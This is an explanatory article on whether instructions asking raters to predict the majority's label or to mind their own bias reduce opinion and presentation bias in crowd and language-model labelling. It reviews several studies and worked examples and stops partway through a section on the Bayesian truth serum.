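# Social-projection and bias-awareness instructions, from crowd workers to language-model evaluators

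## Raters, labels and two kinds of bias

Social-projection and bias-awareness instructions are short additions to the wording of a labelling task, meant to make the labels less biased. In such a task, a rater judges, for example, whether a sentence is neutral or which of two answers is better. The rater can be a person or a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write a reply to a request (the "prompt"). A social-projection instruction (SoPro) asks raters to answer as they believe most other people would. An awareness instruction (AwaRe) tells raters about a bias and asks them to avoid it. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, tried both on paid online workers, and Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, turned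 them into prompts for language models.

### Crowd labels and the majority vote

Crowdsourcing lets anyone who needs thousands of labels buy them from strangers online. For two decades, much of it ran through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Requesters posted small, self-contained tasks, and workers completed them for a few cents each. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) lists data labelling, transcription, surveys and content moderation among the jobs. Amazon's closing notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), gives September 30, 2026 as the last day. Other platforms remain, including Prolific. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds, and found that 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical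 Turk.

A single crowd label is unreliable because some workers rush, some lack the skill, and even careful ones make mistakes. Requesters therefore collect several labels for each item and combine them, most simply by majority vote. They use the result as the "ground truth" for training or scoring a computer system, although it is only the answer most raters gave. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that combined labels from non-experts can match the quality of expert labels on a range of language tasks, and dataset builders widely adopted the method.

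Majority voting works when raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time. With three raters, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven raters, the majority is right almost 99% of the time.

Now take 100 items of which 20 have some feature that pulls raters towards the wrong label. On the 80 ordinary items each rater is right 90% of the time, and on the 20 loaded items only 40% of the time. A single rater still gets 72 + 8 = 80 items right, so one at a time these raters look exactly as good as before. The vote treats them very differently:

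| Raters per item | Independent errors only: right out of 100 | Shared bias: right among the 80 ordinary items | Shared bias: right among the 20 loaded items | Shared bias: right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 8.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 7.0 | 84.8 |
| 11 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 0.4 | 80.4 |

A vote amplifies whatever most raters tend to do. Extra raters therefore make it more likely to be right on the ordinary items, where most raters tend to be right, and more likely to be wrong on the loaded items, where most tend to be wrong. Adding raters raises the total at first, while the gains on the ordinary items outweigh the losses on the loaded ones, but the total never gets far above 85 and then falls back towards 80. Agreement among the raters will not necessarily reveal the problem. If the pull were strong enough that 90% of raters went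 wrong on the loaded items, they would agree on the wrong labels exactly as well as they agree on the right ones elsewhere.

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, measured how much damage this does in practice. Workers on Mechanical Turk, at three US cents a label, decided whether a document was relevant to a search topic, and Eickhoff compared their labels with those of experts at the US standards institute NIST. Four changes to the task page each invited a known bias:

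- **Missing facts.** The page showed extra facts about the document that had little or no bearing on relevance. When it marked them "unknown", the share of "relevant" labels fell to 44%, from 58% without the extra facts.
- **Anchoring.** Workers first had to judge from those near-useless facts alone, and could revise their answer once they saw the document. Their final accuracy was 67%, against 81% for workers who saw everything at once.
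- **Bandwagon effect.** The page showed how earlier workers had voted. Accuracy fell from 80% to 76% even though the counts were true, apparently because later workers followed early mistakes.
- **Decoy effect.** Workers ranked three documents. An irrelevant document came top 12% of the time next to an unrelated alternative, and 35% of the time next to one that resembled it but was worse.

In the main experiment, three workers labelled each of 4,500 topic-document pairs under every design. Labels from the plain page matched the experts' on 79% of pairs, and those from the four altered pages on 63% to 71%. Eickhoff then pooled all the labels from the altered pages and took a majority vote, with a coin toss for ties. The pooled labels were right 69% of the time, no better than those from the individual altered pages, so the four distortions did not noticeably cancel out. Search systems trained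 on the biased labels often ranked documents worse than BM25, a standard formula that needs no training.

### Language models as raters

Language models now do many of the jobs that requesters once gave to crowds. Some of this work is plain labelling, in which a researcher pastes a text into a prompt and asks for a category. The rest is evaluating text written by other models, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain the appeal of model judges in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Expert assessment is thorough but expensive, hard to scale and not always consistent. Older automatic scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, are cheap, but they mostly count words shared with a reference text, so they do badly on stories or instructions, where good answers can differ greatly. A model judge is nearly as cheap and can take meaning into account.

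The survey summarizes the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the surrounding prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the model, and E is the verdict. The verdict may be a score, a yes or no, a pick from a list, or a choice between two candidates, known as pairwise comparison. A prompt for pairwise comparison can consist of just a news article, two summaries and the question of which is better. According to Gu and colleagues, models agree with people more closely on pairwise comparisons than on numerical scores.

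Researchers have been quick to adopt language models as judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. The share using a model judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's judgements against people's. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies with model judges published by the end of February 2026.

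The social sciences have moved more slowly. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 articles published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used a model as a measuring instrument, 25 of them to label data. Companies also seem more cautious than researchers. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed teams that run AI agents (software in which a model carries out multi-step tasks) and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and used model judges as a supplement.

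Human work and model output have also become harder to separate. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 crowd researchers, of whom 58 had used crowds to evaluate model output and 44 had noticed workers submitting text written by a model.

Researchers also use majority votes to combine models' answers, and shared errors limit the benefit there too. Yang and colleagues had three models read 14,171 papers and answer four yes-or-no questions about each, then settled every answer by vote. They checked the answers against human labels on 110 papers. On whether a paper used automatic metrics, the three models matched the human labels 74%, 75% and 70% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have matched about 82% of the time, but it matched only 72%. The sample probably exaggerates the overlap in errors, since it held only papers that the vote had already classed as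 text-generation research, and most of the errors on this question fell on papers that the human annotators placed outside that field. Even so, the vote did not beat the best single model on any of the four questions.

### Deviation from the stated rule

Psychologists describe a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from a norm or from rational judgement. In a labelling task the norm is the instructions, so a bias is a systematic departure from them. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju apply this standard in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, where workers mark statements on controversial topics as biased or neutral in their wording. The workers get a guideline with examples and should follow it whatever they think about the topic. By this definition, raters who follow the rule are not biased even if their label is unpopular, and a whole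 crowd is biased if it breaks the rule in the same direction.

The definition depends on a rule, and often there hardly is one. In 29 of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues identified, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one prompt, the task was to judge whether a post was offensive, with no explanation of what counts as offensive. If a rater then tends to answer "yes", nobody can tell whether that is bias or just the rater's interpretation of the word.

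Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) extend this worry in *Data Bias Management*. They argue that whoever removes a bias from a dataset has to decide what the unbiased labels would be, which introduces another bias, so they prefer to measure the bias and show it to users. Their argument is strong when the labeling guideline is vague, but much weaker when the guideline settles the label and raters depart from it anyway.

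**Opinion bias** is a systematic shift in labels caused by the rater's own view of the topic. Demartini and colleagues give an example from a study in which ordinary people scored the truthfulness of politicians' statements that expert fact-checkers had already graded. Raters who voted Republican scored Republican politicians' statements higher than Democratic raters did, at every level of the experts' truthfulness scale. The pattern reversed for statements by Democratic politicians.

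**Presentation bias** is a systematic shift in ratings caused by how the task shows the items, such as their order, their length or the names attached to them. If a rater comparing two answers picks the one listed first, and again picks whichever comes first after the two are swapped, the rater is choosing by position rather than content. This is order bias, and Sumita and colleagues cite many studies that found it in language models, most often as a preference for the first option. Li and colleagues add that model judges may favour longer answers, and fluent ones with weak reasoning.

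Opinion bias varies with the rater, so a crowd with balanced views can cancel some of it, but if most raters lean the same way, their votes will put it into the ground truth. Presentation bias affects everyone who sees the same page, so a better mix of raters does little to reduce it. The task designer can often remove the cause, however. For instance, a checklist in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) prompts designers to consider whether their task gives workers some idea of how others have judged the same items. The distinction between the two biases matters when comparing people with models, because the 2019 study with crowd workers dealt with opinion bias and the 2024 study with language models dealt mostly with presentation bias.

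### Why change only the wording

Most other remedies add work or computation for every label. Balancing a crowd requires finding out what the workers think and recruiting more people with the underrepresented view. Discounting the labels of strongly biased workers, which Hube and colleagues also raise, requires measuring each worker's opinions too. With models, the usual remedy for order bias is to repeat the question with the options shuffled, which at least doubles the number of queries and doesn't address a preference for long answers. Other methods train additional parameters, add worked examples to the prompt, or have the model write out its reasons before the verdict. Sumita and colleagues object that such methods either fit only one type of bias or make the inputs and outputs longer.

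An added instruction avoids nearly all of this. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, it changes C but not the model P or the item x. It needs no retraining, extra raters or repeated questions, and in principle the same sentence can go in front of any task, whatever the question format. Crowd workers spend a few more seconds reading.

Desai and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's labels substantially and unpredictably. They cite Halterman and Keith (2025), who found that adding a detailed definition of the concept being labeled, which should help a careful reader, sometimes made a model's labels worse.

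## The crowdsourcing study that introduced the instructions

Before testing whether an added sentence reduces opinion bias, researchers need a way to measure how much workers' opinions affect their labels. Hube and colleagues published a short proposal for doing this in 2018, without results. Their 2019 paper reported the experiments and introduced the two instructions.

### Labels first, opinions afterwards

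The study uses ten controversial topics, such as abortion, capital punishment and feminism. Each topic has one main statement that captures the dispute, for instance "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated statements, two supporting the main statement and two opposing it. The opinionated statements come from existing collections of sentences from Wikipedia and ideological books.

Workers first label the wording of each opinionated statement "biased" or "neutral", or answer "I don't know". They then rate their agreement with each of the ten main statements on a five-point scale, from "I strongly agree" to "I strongly disagree". Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether workers' labels are related to their opinions. Asking for opinions last makes sense because workers who have just declared a strong view on abortion might label the abortion statements differently.

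Hube and colleagues hypothesize that workers tend to label a statement neutral when they agree with it. For example, they expect workers who think abortion should be illegal to be more likely than others to label as neutral a statement that calls abortion "the murder of a human baby embryo or fetus". Such workers may sincerely believe the statement is true, but the task is about wording, and the word "murder" expresses a position on abortion whether or not the reader agrees with it.

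Workers differ in how readily they call any statement biased, and the even split between supporting and opposing statements helps separate this tendency from the effect of their opinions. If a worker has a view on all ten topics, exactly 20 of the 40 statements match the worker's views and 20 oppose them, whichever side the worker takes on each topic. Suppose this worker labels 30 statements neutral. A worker who read the guideline generously but had no opinion bias would label about 15 of each kind neutral, whereas a split of 20 and 10 would point to opinion bias.

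Hube and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Yano, Resnik and Smith, in which conservative workers saw more bias at both ends of the political spectrum than moderates did.

### Turning mistakes into a bias score

A split of 20 and 10 is still not proof, because the statements on one side of a dispute may use more neutral wording. Workers who agreed with that side would then show a gap even if they labelled everything correctly. Counting only mistakes avoids this problem. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) worked from incorrect labels. *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2021) used a similar method and expressed it as a formula.

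Gemalmaz and Yin had workers decide whether statements about gun control were factual statements or opinions. Some of the statements suited the liberal side of the debate and some the conservative side. A worker can favour the liberal side by dismissing a conservative fact as an opinion or by accepting a liberal opinion as a fact. The mirror-image mistakes favour the conservative side. The score adds up the mistakes that favour liberals and subtracts those that favour conservatives:

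bias = z(conservative facts called opinions) + z(liberal opinions called facts) − z(liberal facts called opinions) − z(conservative opinions called facts)

Each term starts from an error rate, the share of statements of that type that the worker got wrong. The function z converts this rate into the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely the workers' rates spread) above or below the crowd's average. A positive score means the worker favours liberal statements, and a negative score means the opposite.

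Here is an invented worker who labels three statements of each type. The standard deviation is one third in every row.

| Mistake | Worker's error rate | Crowd's average | z | Sign in the formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative fact called an opinion | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1 | + | +1 |
| Liberal opinion called a fact | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Liberal fact called an opinion | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | − | +1 |
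| Conservative opinion called a fact | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | − | 0 |
| **Bias score** | | | | | **+2** |

The worker accepted two of the three liberal opinions as facts, but the average worker did too, so those mistakes add nothing to the score. The +2 score comes from accepting fewer conservative facts and more liberal facts than the average worker did.

Within each row, the workers' z values average zero by construction, so the bias scores of the whole crowd also average zero. If every worker leans left, the formula shows only who leans further left than the rest. It can reveal that workers with different opinions label differently, but it cannot detect a lean that the whole crowd shares, which is the kind a majority vote makes worse.

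### The two instructions and their reported effects

In the 2019 experiments, workers labelled statements on controversial topics as "neutral" or "opinionated". Gemalmaz and Yin report that, as hypothesised, workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if its stance matched their own. According to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), workers with strong opinions, even experienced ones, produced biased labels.

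The result for experienced workers suggests that people can be practised at labelling and still misjudge wording that favours their own opinions. Requesters often restrict tasks to workers with a long record of accepted work, hoping that these workers read the instructions and take care. That filter should remove most opinion bias if the bias is just carelessness.

Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju then changed the instructions. Under social projection, workers had to label each statement as they believed most other workers would. The requester then collects belief reports, or statements of how other raters would judge an item, instead of the workers' own judgements. These other raters are people doing the same task, not the general public, so to predict their labels a worker still has to think about how people would apply the guideline.

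The awareness reminder kept the question the same but asked workers to reflect on how controversial the topics were and to be mindful that their own opinions could bias their judgements. The idea goes back to the 2018 proposal, in which Hube and colleagues listed "making workers aware of their biases", but not social projection, among the remedies they might try.

Later researchers describe both instructions as successful. Hettiachchi and colleagues write that social projection led to more consistent labels, and Gemalmaz and Yin write that making people aware of their own bias effectively reduced bias in their labels. Sumita and colleagues also assume that social projection worked on people, since they call their own weak result with language models inconsistent with the human one. All three accounts give only the direction of the effects, without effect sizes, significance tests or a comparison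 of the two instructions, so they don't show whether the improvement was large enough to matter to a requester or which instruction worked better.

The instructions could have failed, as another remedy for the same bias had. Gemalmaz and Yin cite a 2020 study in which Duan, Ho and Yin let workers with different beliefs interact while working on the same task. The interaction did not reduce the workers' bias.

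### More consistent labels can still be wrong

The reported benefit of social projection is consistency, which is different from accuracy. Suppose ten workers label a statement that is clearly "opinionated" under the guideline. Five share its stance and five oppose it. Without any special instruction, all five opponents label it correctly, but only two of the five supporters do. Seven of the ten labels are correct, and the share of correct labels differs by 60 percentage points between the two groups.

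Now all ten workers predict the majority's answer instead. If they all expect the same answer, the labels become perfectly consistent and the gap between the camps disappears. But the labels are all correct only if that answer is "opinionated"; if it is "neutral", they are all wrong. Checking whether they are correct therefore requires comparing them with the answer that the guideline requires.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) makes a related criticism, listing the 2019 study among works that conflate two meanings of "bias". An estimate is statistically biased if it is off target on average, while social bias is prejudice against a person or group. If a requester treats the average label as the truth, anyone whose labels lie far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. They may belong to the community that the text is about and notice something that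 others miss.

The criticism is weaker against the 2018 design, which measures workers against a written guideline rather than the average label. It is stronger when success is measured by consistency, because an instruction that moves everyone towards the expected majority also removes well-founded dissent. Requesters may not notice this loss. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites Kapania and colleagues (2023), who found that practitioners could not tell minority opinions from labels that broke the instructions.

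### Opinion effects on gun control

Gemalmaz and Yin looked for the same effect among 110 US workers on Mechanical Turk, of whom 57 leaned liberal, 42 conservative and 11 were neutral. The workers sorted 12 statements into facts and opinions. They had to ignore whether a factual statement was accurate and whether they agreed with an opinion. Another 47 workers decided which side was more likely to use each statement in a debate.

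Across all 12 statements, workers' bias scores were barely correlated with their politics, measured on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative (correlation −0.086, p = 0.374). A negative correlation means that workers favour their own side, but one this small could easily be chance. The average score was 0.18 for liberals, −0.12 for conservatives and −0.47 for neutral workers. If politics were driving the scores, the neutral average should have fallen between the other two.

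The pattern was clearer on the statements that workers most often got wrong. On the three hardest, the correlation was −0.255 (p = 0.007). It was also significant on the hardest one, two and five statements, but not quite on the hardest four (p = 0.057). Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, may be strongest on difficult items. This is plausible, since workers who cannot work out the right label from the wording have little besides their beliefs to guide them. Still, the subsets overlap, each score is based on only a few labels, and a correlation of −0.255 means politics accounts for under 7% of the variation in scores.

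Some of the difficulty may come from the answer key. Gemalmaz and Yin took the factual statements from Wikipedia, rewording them to remove giveaways such as statistics, and based the opinions on arguments from a debating website. They class "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" as factual and "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" as an opinion. Both are causal claims that one could check against data, so a worker who called both factual would not obviously be wrong.

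Gemalmaz and Yin did not try to change how workers label. They built an algorithm that corrects for opinion bias afterwards, using this model of how likely a worker is to call a statement factual:

P("factual") = exp(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pt])

Here c is the worker's position and s is the statement's position, both on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative). The true label t is 0 for a fact and 1 for an opinion. The number p, between 0 and 1, measures how much the worker follows the truth rather than political sympathy. A higher value of a makes all workers more reluctant to answer "factual".

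When a = 2, a worker with p = 0.5 calls an opinion factual with probability exp(−1), or 37%, if it matches the worker's politics exactly, and exp(−2), or 14%, if it comes from the opposite end of the line. The same worker labels a fact correctly every time if it matches the worker's politics exactly, but only 37% of the time if it comes from the opposite end.

The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the labels alone, alternating between inferring the probable true labels and re-estimating everything else. On the gun-control data, it was almost always more accurate than seven other ways of combining labels, including majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of workers. But the data had only 12 statements, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by about eight percentage points.

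Gemalmaz and Yin also ran simulations with 25 workers and 100 statements. The algorithm helped most when the workers' views were widely spread or polarized. When most workers had similar views, it only matched the best existing method. The algorithm learns about bias from differences between workers, so it can learn little when they agree. An instruction that changed the labels themselves would therefore be most valuable when workers have similar views.

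### Opinion effects in fact-checking

Evidence from fact-checking is mixed. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, tested the earlier example of opinion bias, the tendency to believe politicians from one's own party. They first searched an older dataset for patterns and found that workers, especially Republicans, had a slight tendency to overrate statements that confirmed their political views. They then registered their hypotheses before collecting new data.

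In the new study, 302 US workers rated the truthfulness of political statements that professional fact-checkers had already graded. Draws and colleagues put both sets of ratings on a scale of −1, 0 and 1, then subtracted the fact-checker's grade from the worker's. Workers rated statements too high by 0.33 on average. They also overrated statements more when they liked the speaker and underrated them when they disliked the speaker, with a correlation of 0.25 (p < 0.001).

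In the test of party loyalty, by contrast, Draws and colleagues found no significant evidence that a match between a worker's party and a statement's party affected the errors (F = 1.59, p = 0.112), and they drew no conclusion either way. Party is a rough measure of opinion, because a Democrat may not agree with everything a Democratic politician says. Also, a third of the political statements came from Australian politics, where the American workers had no party of their own. Hube and colleagues measured opinion more directly by asking workers for their view on each topic.

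Workers rated how much they liked the speaker during the same task, so the correlation with liking may exist because statements that seemed true made their speakers more likeable, rather than because liking a speaker made the statements seem true.

Draws and colleagues also show that an opinion effect can make labels more accurate. Workers generally rate statements as too truthful, so distrust of the other side brings their ratings closer to the experts' grades. In the older dataset, the average worker judged statements from other parties more accurately than statements from their own. An instruction that removed the distrust but not the general tendency to overrate truthfulness would make those labels less biased by opinion but also less accurate.

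In the same study, workers who were more confident in their ratings made larger errors on average (p < 0.001). A requester who kept only the most confident workers would therefore probably not get better labels.

### Attitudes and hate speech

Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 Mechanical Turk workers each label 30 tweets aimed at public figures as sexist hate speech or not. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their politics, personality, moral identity and attitudes towards women. All four were significantly related to how often workers agreed with the expert labels and to how many tweets they tagged as hate speech.

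A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which Hettiachchi and colleagues cite, shows the direction of such effects more clearly. Conservative raters and raters who scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

It is harder to say how much of this is opinion bias in the sense of breaking a rule. Hettiachchi and colleagues defined four specific categories, such as threats and sexualised abuse, plus a fifth for anything else the rater thinks should count as hate speech. The experts put 20 of the 50 hateful tweets in that fifth category. For those tweets, the guideline relies on raters' own opinions, so a worker who disagrees with the experts has not necessarily broken it. Hettiachchi and colleagues also warn that the expert labels are not equivalent to ground truth.

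They also interviewed nine workers and concluded that both working conditions and personal attitudes affect the labels. Requesters can reject work and refuse to pay for it, so workers have a reason to guess the answer the requester wants. Some may therefore already be predicting other people's judgements without being told to, and a social-projection instruction would change less for them than for workers who had been giving their own view.

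## Why asking people for the majority's answer can reduce bias

A worker who has to guess how others will label a statement usually starts from their own reaction to it. Psychologists call this tendency to assume that other people think as we do social projection. Katz and Allport found in 1931 that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more of their fellow students to have cheated, and Holmes reviewed the early research in 1968. The social-projection instruction can work only because this projection is incomplete. If workers attributed their own view to everyone else, asking for the majority's answer would produce the same labels as before.

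### How far people project

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave 320 Stanford students one of four short stories, each ending in a choice between two options. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves. In one story, a supermarket has filmed a customer's praise and wants the customer to sign a release so it can use the footage in a commercial. Students who would sign expected 76% of their peers to sign, while students who would refuse expected 57% to sign. Across the four stories, students who chose the first option estimated on average that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, compared with 48.5% among students who rejected it.

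Despite the name, "false consensus" means only that people think their own choice is more common than those who chose differently do, not that they believe they are in the majority. The students who refused to sign knew that most others would sign, but they thought refusal was more common than the signers did. The two groups' estimates of other people differed by only 17 points even though their own choices were opposite, and this small gap is the useful fact for labelling.

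The social-projection instruction asks for a label rather than a percentage, so a worker has to convert their estimate into the answer that seems more likely to be the majority's. The table shows the resulting labels for the four stories, assuming every student in a camp held that camp's average estimate.

| Story and first option | Students who chose it | Their estimate of its share | Other students' estimate | Majority answer they would predict |
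|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket: sign the release | 66% | 76% | 57% | Both camps: sign (right) |
| Term paper: write it alone | 80% | 67% | 46% | Each camp: its own choice |
| Speeding ticket: pay the fine | 46% | 72% | 52% | Both camps: pay (wrong) |
| Space programme: vote for a cutback | 40% | 48% | 39% | Both camps: vote against (right) |

The disagreement disappears in three stories but is unchanged in the term-paper story. In the speeding story, both groups would give the less popular answer, although the true majority was narrow, 43 students to 37.

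Some projection is reasonable. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, describe Robyn Dawes's argument that a person's own answer is a sample of one and deserves some weight. Someone who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents should expect more blue chips than someone who has drawn nothing. Similarly, if every percentage of people answering "yes" seemed equally likely beforehand, someone who answers "yes" should estimate 67% and someone who answers "no" should estimate 33%, a wider gap than Ross and colleagues found. But people usually know more than that beforehand, and Krueger and Clement report that people tend to project more than the statistics justify.

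In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree. Without further instructions, students who agreed with a statement estimated 58% on average, and those who disagreed estimated 45%. Explaining the bias to students beforehand made no significant difference. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, and this fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Raters who ignored their own reactions entirely would therefore probably be worse at predicting other people's.

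Some projection is harder to defend as inference. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) asked people to predict how willing others would be to continue a tedious task. People projected their own current taste for the work onto the others, even though the experimenters had manipulated those tastes and the difference was obvious.

The wording of a question also affects projection. In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, people showed more false consensus when a question was general than when it was specific and left less room for interpretation. A labelling guideline that defines "neutral" precisely should therefore reduce projection as well as disagreement.

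### A weighted average

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what incomplete projection does to labels:

belief report = w × own judgement + (1 − w) × knowledge shared by all

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly raters project. At w = 1 they report their own judgement and the instruction changes nothing. At w = 0 they all give the same answer.

Suppose raters score how neutral a statement's wording is, from 0 to 100. Those who agree with the statement give it 70 on average, and those who disagree give it 40. Everyone knows the topic is controversial and expects an average of about 50. If raters give their own score a weight of w = 0.4 and this shared expectation a weight of 0.6, the first group predicts 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58, and the second predicts 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 46. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 12. The shared expectation adds the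 same 30 points to both predictions, so it doesn't affect the difference between them, and the gap always shrinks to w times its original size.

This fits the result of the 2019 crowdsourcing study, which, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), reduced biases that come from strong opinions. Strong opinions push the answers of supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so asking both groups for the majority's answer brings their answers closer by giving them a common reference point.

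An error that everyone shares behaves differently. Suppose the guideline puts the correct score at 20, because the wording is plainly slanted. With equal numbers in the two groups, the judgements average 55, which is 35 points too high. The belief reports average 52, still 32 points too high, and even the small improvement is luck. If raters had correctly expected an average of 55, their belief reports would also have averaged 55, with the whole error intact. If they had expected 65, the error would have grown to 41 points. In general:

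average error of belief reports = w × average error of judgements + (1 − w) × error in shared knowledge

Raters who predict the crowd perfectly reproduce the crowd's average mistake.

### Democrats and Republicans judging arguments

The most direct test of this mechanism comes from Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*. They recruited 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans for two experiments on whether statements about controversial topics count as arguments. One statement begins "More guns equals less crime"; another says that a higher minimum wage would lift people out of poverty. Participants read a definition of an argument, with examples, and moved a slider from 0 ("definitely not an argument") to 1 ("definitely an argument"). The task was about the form of the statement, so agreeing with it should not have affected their ratings.

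In the first experiment, 1,260 people judged six statements. They then went through the same statements again and gave a range in which they expected the average answer of about 1,000 other participants to fall, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Jakobsen and colleagues used the midpoint of the range as the belief report. The analysis covers four of the statements, two from each side of politics. These are the mean scores:

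| Experiment 1 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic arguments, own judgement | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Democratic arguments, belief report | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Republican arguments, own judgement | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Republican arguments, belief report | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Democrats and Republicans were each more willing to recognize their own side's arguments, but this gap shrank by about 70% to 75% when people predicted others' answers instead of giving their own. The gap in medians, on which Jakobsen and colleagues base their conclusion, shrank even more, from 0.15 to 0.02 for Democratic arguments and from 0.14 to 0.01 for Republican ones. The remaining differences between the parties' predictions were small but statistically significant.

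Half of the participants could earn a bonus if their range contained the true average, and a narrower range paid more. The bonus had no notable effect on the belief reports (p = 0.07 for Democratic arguments and 0.88 for Republican ones). Requesters can therefore skip the payment, though this may not hold for every task. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) found that workers analysing content were more accurate when thinking about their peers' responses was combined with financial incentives.

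In the second experiment, 330 new participants made separate predictions for Democrats and for Republicans. The two predictions moved in opposite directions, so people were thinking about what each party would answer, not just putting the slider in the middle because the crowd was divided. Combining the two predictions again left almost no gap between the parties. The difference in medians fell from 0.05 to 0.01 for Democratic arguments and from 0.10 to 0.01 for Republican ones.

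The predictions were sometimes wrong, however. Republicans rated the Democratic arguments at 0.62 and expected the mixed crowd to rate them lower, at 0.56, but the crowd rated them higher. Participants in both parties overestimated how harshly Republicans would judge these arguments. For the Republican arguments, they expected Democrats to be harsher and Republicans more generous than they were, and these two errors roughly cancelled out.

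Under the weighting model, the means imply a w of about 0.3 for Democratic arguments and 0.25 for Republican ones. They also imply a shared expectation of 0.53 for the Democratic arguments, well below the true average of 0.67, and 0.49 for the Republican ones, close to the true 0.50. With two groups and two unknowns, the model always fits exactly, so these estimates don't test it. But they do indicate that the parties agreed more about the Democratic arguments partly because they shared a mistaken belief about Republicans.

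Jakobsen and colleagues deliberately chose statements that met their written definition of an argument, so the correct answer was always near the top of the scale. By that standard, belief reports made the labels for Democratic arguments less accurate, lowering their average from 0.67 to 0.58, and left the average for Republican arguments about the same. The researchers still count the change as a success because they define bias as a difference between groups and aim to recover the average judgement of a balanced population.

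Belief reports also help with that aim because they vary much less from person to person than judgements do. In Experiment 1, their standard deviation was roughly half that of the judgements. With few raters, this lower variation matters more than a somewhat mistaken expectation of what the majority thinks. Jakobsen and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from their data and found that belief reports came closer than judgements to the population average with fewer than 19 raters per item. Most projects use between one and five. When all the raters came from one party, the advantage lasted up to about 40 raters. Beyond these numbers, the variation in individual judgements averages out, but the shared mistaken expectation remains.

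Unlike an ordinary crowd, the study's participants also knew that the people whose answers they were predicting were half Democrats and half Republicans. Workers who are asked only about "most other workers" have to guess who those workers are, and if they correctly guess that the crowd leans left, their predictions will lean left too. Jakobsen and colleagues also tested only statements on which a pilot study had found a partisan gap, and all participants gave their own judgement before predicting others' answers.

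### Schemes that keep the rater's own answer

Economists have designed payment schemes that resemble the social-projection instruction in comparing raters with their peers, but these schemes are meant to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. In the basic form of peer prediction, raters report only their own judgement. The scheme uses each rater's report to forecast how likely another rater is to give each possible answer, then pays the first rater according to how well the forecast fits the other's actual answer. Misreporting makes the forecast less accurate, which lowers the expected payment. The drawback is that whoever runs the scheme must know in advance how different raters' judgements are related.

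Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking raters two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? An answer then earns

log(share of raters who gave it ÷ average share that raters predicted)

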